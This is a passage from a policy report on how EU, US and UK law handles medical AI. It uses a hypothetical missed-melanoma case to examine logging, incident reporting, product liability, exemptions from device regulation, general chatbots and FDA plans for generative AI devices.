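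Six months is too short for the melanoma software, because a missed melanoma may not be discovered for a year or more. An assessor could reasonably argue for several years. The company might reply that data protection law discourages it from storing photographs of patients for that long. It could leave the photographs in the practice's medical records and keep only a reference to them, but the AI Act does not specify which solution is right.

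### One missed melanoma

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman shows her general practitioner a mole on her calf. The doctor photographs it, the software does not flag it, and the patient goes home. Eleven months later, a dermatologist finds a melanoma that has spread to a lymph node. The example assumes that the AI Act's duties for devices already apply and that the company has kept its logs for three years.

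Several things could have gone wrong, and investigators need different records to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What investigators need from the log |
|---|---|
| Poor photograph | The photograph, the result of the quality check and any earlier rejections |
| Model error | The score, the threshold and the software version |
| Technical fault | The same details, to see whether a repeat run gives the same score |
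| Ignored warning | The messages on the screen and what the doctor did next |
| Too much trust in the software | The doctor's own decision, entered before the result appeared |

The photograph passed the quality check at the first attempt. The model's score was 0.27, just below the referral threshold of 0.30. When the engineers run the same version on the same photograph, they get 0.27 again, so a temporary technical fault is unlikely. Three dermatologists then review the photograph among 50 others, without knowing what happened to the patient, and two of them would have referred her. The photograph was therefore good enough, and the model made an error.

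The log also shows that the doctor first entered "refer" and changed it to "no referral" after the software showed no flag. The screen displayed its usual notice that the software does not flag about 1 in 10 melanomas. The company can record this change only because it redesigned the screen after its first oversight test.

The engineers also notice that the phone's camera app had received an update a month before the visit. They photograph 60 known melanomas with the old and new versions of the app. The software finds 54 with the old version but only 42 with the new one, which smooths the texture of the skin. The company could not have learned this from one patient's log alone, but used the log to decide what to test.

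### Who has to report the harm

The manufacturer can't investigate a case it hasn't heard of. The MDR requires member states only to encourage doctors and patients to report suspected serious incidents, although some countries, including Germany, require health professionals to report them. Article 26 of the AI Act would require the practice to inform the manufacturer immediately after identifying a serious incident. In draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). This duty would be an improvement, but it would disappear if the device reform removed devices from most of the AI Act. It also depends on the general practitioner hearing about the diagnosis, and the dermatologist may not know that anyone used the software.

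Once the company knows of the case, it must decide whether the miss is a serious incident. Under the MDR, incidents include malfunctions, deterioration in performance, use errors caused by the device's design, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The harm here is serious enough, but the company could argue that a product with a stated sensitivity of 90% has not malfunctioned when it misses one melanoma. Not reporting the case on those grounds would be risky, because the MDR requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether to report an incident to report it anyway.

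The table gives the deadlines for manufacturers, counted from the day they become aware of the problem.

| What happened | Law | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | MDR | 2 days |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | MDR | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | MDR | 15 days |
| Significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects | MDR | None fixed |
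| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

The company had anticipated missed melanomas in its risk analysis, so it may have 15 days to report the incident. If the patient dies, it has 10 days. The company can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. The device reform would extend the deadline for certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to Arthur Cox.

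The last row of the table reflects a rule against double reporting. Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of other high-risk systems to report deaths and serious injuries, but device makers already report these under the MDR, so they report only breaches of fundamental-rights law under the AI Act. If the investigation showed that the software missed far more melanomas in dark skin, and this amounted to unlawful discrimination, the company might have to report the injury under the MDR and the discrimination under the AI Act. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but the provision that makes devices high-risk does not apply until August 2028, so device makers probably have nothing to report under it yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers a form for these reports, and the guidance still appears to be a draft.

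Trend reports, in the fourth row, partly address the objection that incident reports describe one patient at a time. The manufacturer has to decide in advance how many incidents to expect and what counts as a significant increase. Suppose the melanoma company normally hears of 20 missed melanomas a year and treats 30 or more as a significant increase, which would happen by chance about once in 45 years. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%, misses would rise to two and a half times their usual level, and the company would expect about 50 reports. If sensitivity fell only to 85%, it would expect 30 and have a roughly even chance of reaching the threshold. But the reports would arrive months or years late, so the company would still need to check unflagged lesions regularly.

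### What the company must do next

The company has to investigate the incident without delay and assess the risk to other patients. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An automatic software update could destroy the evidence, so the company should save a working copy of the old version before it releases a new one. The authorities can ask for documents, monitor the investigation or start their own.

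In this case, the company has good reason to act before it has a permanent fix. It could tell practices to turn off the camera's smoothing or stop using that phone, and then release a version that detects smoothed images. The MDR calls this a field safety corrective action. The company has to report it to the authorities, normally in advance, and send users a field safety notice that explains the problem "without understating the level of risk". It should also advise practices to recall patients whose lesions the software did not flag after the camera update. That may be hard to organise, but the other measures would not help patients whose cancers had already been missed.

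The investigation ends with a final report to the authority, but the manufacturer must also use the findings to update the risk file and the post-market surveillance plan. The plan might now require a test after every major camera update. Article 72 of the AI Act requires a similar monitoring plan, which device companies can merge with the one they already have. The Digital Omnibus replaced a binding template for the Article 72 plan with Commission guidance, due by September 2027.

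### Who pays the patient

The patient's most promising claim is probably against the manufacturer. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software and AI and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. It also removes the 500-euro minimum for claims and the ceiling on liability, according to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*.

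Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed melanoma would hardly prove a defect, since the screen displayed a warning about such misses. The results of the test in which the software missed 18 of 60 melanomas are much better evidence, but they are in the company's files.

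The directive addresses this problem by letting an injured person ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three situations in which courts must also presume a defect: the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative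 medical devices as examples of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

Under the second presumption, if the company had broken an AI Act requirement, such as one on robustness, the patient might not need to prove the defect in any other way. Exempting devices from Articles 9 to 15 would leave patients with fewer requirements to rely on, unless the Commission added equivalent ones to the MDR.

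Short log retention could weaken the first presumption. A company that refuses to hand over a log risks losing the case, but one that lawfully deleted the log after six months has nothing to hand over, and the patient would then have to rely on the rule for complex cases. A log can also clear the company by showing that the doctor ignored a rejected photograph, so a company that keeps fewer records to protect itself could be making a mistake. Claims can arise up to ten years after a product goes on sale, and sometimes later, so the legal minimum of six months seems too short for medical devices.

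The company might also argue that the software was sound when it went on sale and that the phone maker's update caused the problem. This is unlikely to succeed, because a manufacturer that still controls its software remains liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. The company could also blame the doctor, but under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The patient can claim the full amount from the company, which can then try to recover a share from the doctor's insurer. The company's strongest argument may be that the cancer had already spread at the first visit, which experts would have to assess.

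Under the MDR, an authority that believes a device has caused damage must, on request, help the injured patient get the manufacturer's documents, unless the courts normally handle such requests. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

Because this is a directive, each member state has to pass its own law to apply it. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament. Individuals generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient could be worse off than a German one until Austria passes its law.

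### The doctor and the hospital

The directive covers products, not medical care, so a claim against the general practitioner depends on national law. In most countries the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague. The log could hurt the doctor's case because it shows that the doctor abandoned a correct decision. The doctor's lawyer could answer that the product had passed its assessment and that nobody had warned practices about the camera update. Courts have little experience with such cases, so it is hard to predict how much reliance on software they will accept.

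The practice or hospital may be liable for its staff's actions, or for its own failures, such as letting untrained people use the software or ignoring a safety notice. Failing to meet the duties in Article 26 would probably count as evidence of fault. Some countries go further. French public hospitals can be liable without fault for injuries from defective equipment, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU product liability law allows this.

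Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, warn that responsibility can become diffuse when human control exists formally but is limited in practice. Liability law reduces this danger for the patient, who can claim full compensation from any liable party. It protects the doctor less, since they may still have to explain in court why they followed a product designed to influence them.

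In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier as well, with common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In October 2026 Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported renewed calls for legislation, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, described a split among members of the European Parliament. The withdrawal matters less to the melanoma patient than to many other people, because she has a physical injury and can use the product liability rules. Those rules do not help someone whom an AI system treated unfairly but did not injure.

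### The American rules

In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but doctors' offices are exempt, so the general practitioner in this case would have no federal duty to report the missed melanoma.

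American law has no direct equivalent of the MDR's responsible person, but the FDA's quality rule now incorporates ISO 13485, which requires a management representative. Executives can face prosecution for violations they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about them. Compensation depends mostly on state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many claims under state law. That protection generally doesn't extend to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, so patients may find it harder to sue over devices with premarket approval, which receive the FDA's most thorough review.

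### What the guidelines mean by accountability

In 2019, the EU expert group took a broad view of accountability that included independent audits, reporting and reduction of harmful effects, documentation of difficult trade-offs, protection for people who raise concerns, and accessible redress. Most of these now exist in law, though often in a narrower form.

| Part of accountability | Legal form in the EU | Limit |
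|---|---|---|
| Audit | Notified bodies; under the AI Act, authorities can also see training data and, as a last resort, source code | Outside researchers have no right of access |
| Reporting harm | Incident and trend reports | Mostly injuries and breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Documenting trade-offs | The risk management file | Covers safety better than other values, and is usually confidential |
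| Protecting people who report problems | The EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act | Mainly protects people who learn of a breach through their work |
| Redress | Product liability and national law; complaints to an authority under Article 85 of the AI Act | A complaint does not entitle anyone to compensation |

An engineer at the melanoma company who discovered that managers had hidden the camera problem would have reasonably good protection. The expert group also wanted to protect campaign groups and trade unions that report legitimate concerns, but the whistleblower directive protects them much less.

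Patients with a serious physical injury have the strongest redress. A patient who spent six weeks worrying about a harmless mole would probably get nothing from the manufacturer, because the new directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Most people would accept that for a single false alarm, but it is harder to accept when the software repeatedly rejects a group of patients' photographs because of their skin colour. Those patients may have a claim under national discrimination law, but they would first have to find out that the software treats other patients differently.

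## What the guidelines ask for and device regulation leaves out

The melanoma company has to analyse risks, run studies and report incidents because its instructions state a medical purpose. These duties don't apply to software with no stated medical purpose, or to some software that has one. Device rules also omit some of the values in the ethics guidelines, so a product can pass every test without anyone asking how it affects the dermatology waiting list or whether patients had a say in its design. Software not subject to these duties is probably the more serious problem, because nobody has to check even its accuracy.

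The table shows how the law would treat five ways of getting a computer's advice about skin.

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The melanoma software | Device, reviewed by the FDA | Device, assessed by a notified body |
| A calculator that estimates a patient's five-year melanoma risk for doctors, without a photograph | Probably no FDA review | Device, probably class IIa |
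| An app that tracks time in the sun and suggests sunscreen | Wellness product | Wellness product |
| Melanoma software that a university hospital builds for its own patients | Unsettled | Device, but without a notified body |
| A general chatbot that a patient asks about a mole | No FDA review | Not a device unless its maker claims a medical purpose |

### Decision support without FDA review

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the American definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

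- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one. Software for patients doesn't qualify.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

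The melanoma software fails the first condition, but the risk calculator might meet it, since it uses only the patient's age, skin type, number of moles and family history. But until recently, the FDA held that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition.

The FDA relaxed this position on 6 January 2026, without inviting public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency will not enforce its device requirements for some such scores, though it did not declare them exempt. One example is software that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The software would still need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants of no established relevance. The FDA will also not enforce the requirements for software that gives a single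 recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Cooley reads this as taking such software out of the device category, but the FDA's wording fits Gonzalez and Newberger's narrower reading better. Under that reading, the agency could resume enforcement without any change in the statute.

None of the four conditions sets a minimum accuracy. According to Cooley, the FDA still counts software that lacks verification and validation as a device, so the company would have to test the calculator. But it would judge the results itself, and no reviewer would see them. Gonzalez and Newberger, whose firm advises device companies, support less regulation of low-risk software but ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

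The exemption also affects how companies design their products. In its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, the Reason Foundation complains that developers remove time-sensitive alerts and exact probabilities to avoid device status, leaving doctors with weaker tools. The foundation campaigns for less regulation, but the incentive it describes is real. The new guidance weakens that incentive for long-term risk scores but leaves it in place for urgent alerts.

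### The Epic sepsis model

The most visible failures of untested software have also been in urgent alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

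In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

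At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. It missed another 1,709 stays with sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, and released a new version in 2022. The objection is fair, but the need for tuning also meant that a hospital could not rely on the developer's figures. Since 2022 the FDA's guidance has treated sepsis alerts as devices, because doctors have little time to question them. A study like the IDx-DR trial would very likely have revealed the model's low sensitivity before hundreds of hospitals started using it.

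### Wellness products

On the day it relaxed its position on decision support, the FDA also widened its policy on wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger report that wearable products can now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without review if they are non-invasive, make no medical claims and do not guide treatment. The FDA had previously warned the maker of the Whoop wristband that estimating blood pressure was inherently diagnostic. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that offers personalised wellness advice, and the company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no submission.

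If a wellness product shows figures that resemble clinical ones, its maker has to validate them, but the FDA does not specify the test. The product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it must not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse consumers. It could also lead someone with a dangerous reading to ignore a message that sounds optional.

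### Software that hospitals make for themselves

Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital can make a device for its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark. It must show that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. It also needs a suitable quality management system, documentation of the design and performance, and a public declaration that the device meets Annex I, with reasons for any exceptions. It must review its experience with the device, and it must not pass the device to another organisation or make it on an industrial scale.

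A university hospital that trained its own melanoma software would therefore face much the same safety requirements as the company. The main difference is that no outsider has to check the software before it is used on the first patient. The hospital could also argue that, because no third party has to assess the software, it is not high-risk under the AI Act, but this is one of the uncertainties that Semedo and colleagues found.

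In the United States, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed a separate legal regime for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that Congress should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan. Gottlieb had already argued, in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, that treating analytical tools as devices could keep them out of patients' electronic records, where they would be most useful.

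There is a good case for a lighter procedure. A hospital that builds a model for 2,000 patients a year can't spread the cost of a full application over thousands of customers, and its own doctors can check the results against later diagnoses. But the people checking the model would often be colleagues of the people who built it. The regime would protect patients better if somebody outside the department had to test each model on cases the developers had never seen. It would also need a rule for models that other hospitals adopt, because the Epic case showed how much accuracy can drop when a model is used somewhere new.

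Like Gottlieb, a researcher named Bergman called for a federal law on clinical AI, in an interview published with Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. Bergman would let the law override state laws only if it contained "a real federal standard".

### General chatbots

Suppose the patient with the mole on her calf had photographed it at home and asked a general chatbot whether it looked dangerous. The chatbot might well have given a better answer than the melanoma software. But its maker can avoid claiming a medical purpose, and so would not have needed to measure the chatbot's sensitivity, test it on dark skin or report the case if it was wrong.

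People use chatbots for medical questions regardless. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers health advice from commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

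The AI Act's rules for chatbots and general-purpose models do not require anyone to test a general chatbot's medical advice. Regulating every chatbot as a medical device would be hard to justify, because people also use the same program to plan holidays and correct essays. It might be better for regulators to step in when there is evidence that many people use a chatbot for medical purposes. They could then require the maker to test its answers to common medical questions and publish the results, without having to approve the whole product.

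Doctors use general tools too. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA, in guidance on software that listens to consultations, confirmed that products are not devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Such a summary can still harm a patient. If it left out that a mole had been bleeding for a month and the doctor didn't notice the omission, the dermatologist might give the patient a later appointment.

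### Generative AI at the FDA and the MHRA

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate such devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is not guidance, does not change policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

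The paper sorts products by how much they do and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, as Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). A generative version of the melanoma software might describe the lesion, tell the doctor to refer the patient, write a referral for the doctor to approve, or send the referral itself. Each step leaves less room for a person to catch a mistake. The FDA may also want tighter controls on products for patients, who are less able than doctors to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

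Testers can't try every possible question and answer, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first go through standard tests of knowledge and safety, known as benchmarks. The company would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running the product silently alongside doctors or having clinicians judge its answers.

Generative products may also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two products each judge 90% of lesions correctly. One always gets the same 10% wrong, while the other has an independent 10% chance of error on every attempt. Both would get the same score on a single test. But if doctors asked three times and took the majority answer, the second product would be right 97.2% of the time and the first still only 90%. A useful benchmark would therefore ask each question more than once.

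More basically, Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how a company should specify what a generative product must do, although any pass mark depends on that specification. The correct output of the original melanoma software is either a flag or no flag, but when a product writes a paragraph of advice, someone first has to decide whether mentioning melanoma as one of six possibilities counts as correct.

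Many companies build on a foundation model, a large general model that another firm supplies and may change. The FDA suggests that these suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. This would help a reviewer more than it would help the melanoma company, which still would not know when the supplier was about to change the model.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already trying a similar approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone using an AI voice. Lenz observes that the FDA has allowed this trade-off in principle before but has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring is a weak substitute for evidence before sale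 if nobody learns the outcomes. A company can easily count calls, but it may never hear about a patient who stopped calling because the therapy made things worse.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency still planned to develop a policy as of early November.

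The MHRA is moving in the same direction. Besides staged authorisation, the British commission recommended letting the public look up safety information and incidents for individual AI devices, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN reports that the commission also wants more oversight of some products that manufacturers now place in class I themselves. According to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), the MHRA's 2030 strategy includes a new centre for AI and digital health and more reliance on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA. Neither agency's plans would automatically cover a general chatbot, because its maker could still say it had no medical purpose.

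### Privacy has its own laws

Unlike the other values that device assessors mostly do not check, privacy is already legally binding. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data, gives patients rights over their data and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The melanoma company needs a legal basis for every photograph it uses in training, and a separate authority enforces this. The notified body checks IT security but does not certify that the company obtained the photographs lawfully.

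From 2029, the European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in 2025, will let companies and researchers apply for permits to use many kinds of health records in a secure environment, including for testing medical AI. Patients will be able to opt out. Such access might finally let the melanoma company compare its unflagged lesions with cancer registries. But Semedo and colleagues found that researchers were unsure how the MDR fits together with the GDPR and the Health Data Space.

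American privacy law depends more on who holds the data. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It protects a photograph in a doctor's records, but generally not a copy that the patient uploads to a consumer chatbot.

### Why Articles 27 and 86 do not help

The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) and right to an explanation (Article 86) would fill other gaps if they covered devices. In the assessment, an organisation must describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

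But both articles cover only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which are high-risk under Article 6(2), whereas devices become high-risk under Article 6(1). Patients would therefore lose nothing under these articles if devices moved to Section B, as proposed. A device can still come under both articles if its use is listed in Annex III, as with software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

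The result is hard to defend from the patient's point of view. A patient can ask for an explanation if software places them low in an emergency department's queue, but not if software fails to flag their melanoma, even though Article 86 mentions adverse effects on health. The GDPR partly makes up for the missing assessment, because it requires organisations that process health data on a large scale to assess the risks to people's rights. A hospital must normally do this, but a doctor practising alone generally does not have to.

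### Environmental and social effects

Environmental goals for devices remain voluntary, and the melanoma software's electricity use hardly matters. If analyzing each photograph takes one watt-hour, 200,000 uses a year would take 200 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a refrigerator. At 250 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that would emit 50 kilograms a year.

The journeys the software causes matter much more. With a specificity of 80%, it flags 39,200 harmless lesions a year. If each one leads to a 20-kilometre return trip by car, at 150 grams per kilometre, the trips produce about 118 tonnes. (These figures are invented, and doctors would have referred some of those patients anyway.) A small improvement in specificity would therefore reduce emissions more than a much more efficient model would. Computing could matter more for a large generative model that processes long records for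 every patient.

Those patients also need appointments. A manufacturer's risk analysis covers the patient with the flagged mole but rarely the melanoma patient who waits three weeks longer because the clinic is full. The company can't calculate this effect on its own because it depends on how many dermatologists work in the area. Software that would overwhelm clinics in one region might benefit a neighbouring region with spare appointments.

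### Involving patients and giving them fair access

Usability testing requires manufacturers to involve the people who operate a device, who in the case of the melanoma software are doctors. Nobody has to ask patients, who might raise problems that doctors would miss, such as how it feels when the software rejects a photograph of dark skin three times. The AI Act mentions the participation of affected people only in its article on voluntary codes.

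Public workshops influenced the British commission's recommendations. The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held them with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first, insisted on human oversight, and wanted no group to receive worse care because of AI, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. As part of its response, the commission recommended that patients be able to expect to know when AI is involved in their care. However, consulting people about the rules is different from involving them in the design of a product. A company could easily satisfy a requirement to hold meetings without changing its software. It would be better to ask the company which suggestions it received, what it changed, and why it rejected the rest.

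Device law does even less about access. The melanoma software could be equally accurate for everyone and still reach only wealthy practices because it is expensive or its instructions allow only recent phones. The MHRA version of the commission's foreword asks readers to judge every recommendation by its effect on "everyone", but a device assessor cannot control prices or which regions buy a product. The health-allocation software in the Obermeyer study also affected access to care, but it did not diagnose anyone, so device law probably would not have covered it.

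### Who should deal with what device rules omit?

Many of these matters are better handled by hospitals, payers and the public bodies that assess health technology. These assessment bodies advise health systems on whether a product is worth using, and they can consider costs, staff and waiting lists. In 2025 England's assessment body, NICE, conditionally recommended a skin-cancer AI called DERM for use in the National Health Service while hospitals collected more evidence, including on black and brown skin. In Germany, a federal authority checks data protection before public insurers have to pay for an approved health app.

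But NICE assesses only a small share of the software that hospitals buy, and a general practice has no department to assess software itself. Owens told MedTech Dive that academic centres such as hers examine AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who should make sure the tools keep working. In Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, Mello says that the systems for evaluating and regulating health AI have not kept pace with its adoption. If checks were entirely voluntary, large hospitals would probably test their software, while small practices would rely on the vendor's claims.

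Opponents of more regulation answer that patients already wait too long for good products. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) points out that DermaSensor received authorisation in Europe and Australia three years before the United States, and that an AI for chest X-rays can identify 124 findings abroad but only five under its American authorisation. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, from AI leaders at two large health systems, attributes uncertainty and slow adoption to fragmented rules. Delay harms patients, since some of the cancers that DermaSensor could have found in those three years presumably went undetected. But the comparison provides little evidence about the effects of environmental or social requirements, because neither the United States nor Europe imposed any.

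An assessor should not have to decide whether a region has enough dermatologists, and a fixed limit on referrals or electricity would make little sense for a product used in many places. A disclosure duty would be much easier to meet, because the melanoma company already knows, or could easily find out, how many referrals to expect per 1,000 lesions, which phones and languages the software supports, how much energy it uses, and what patients said during its development. The assessor could check that these statements are accurate without setting a pass mark, and the health system could decide how to act on them.

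Small practices would still need help to use the information. HTN reports that the British commission has proposed a shared toolkit for judging whether an organisation is ready for an AI product, and contracts that set out what the manufacturer and the buyer must each do. Both would be useful for the melanoma software, but neither would help a patient who asks a chatbot at home.
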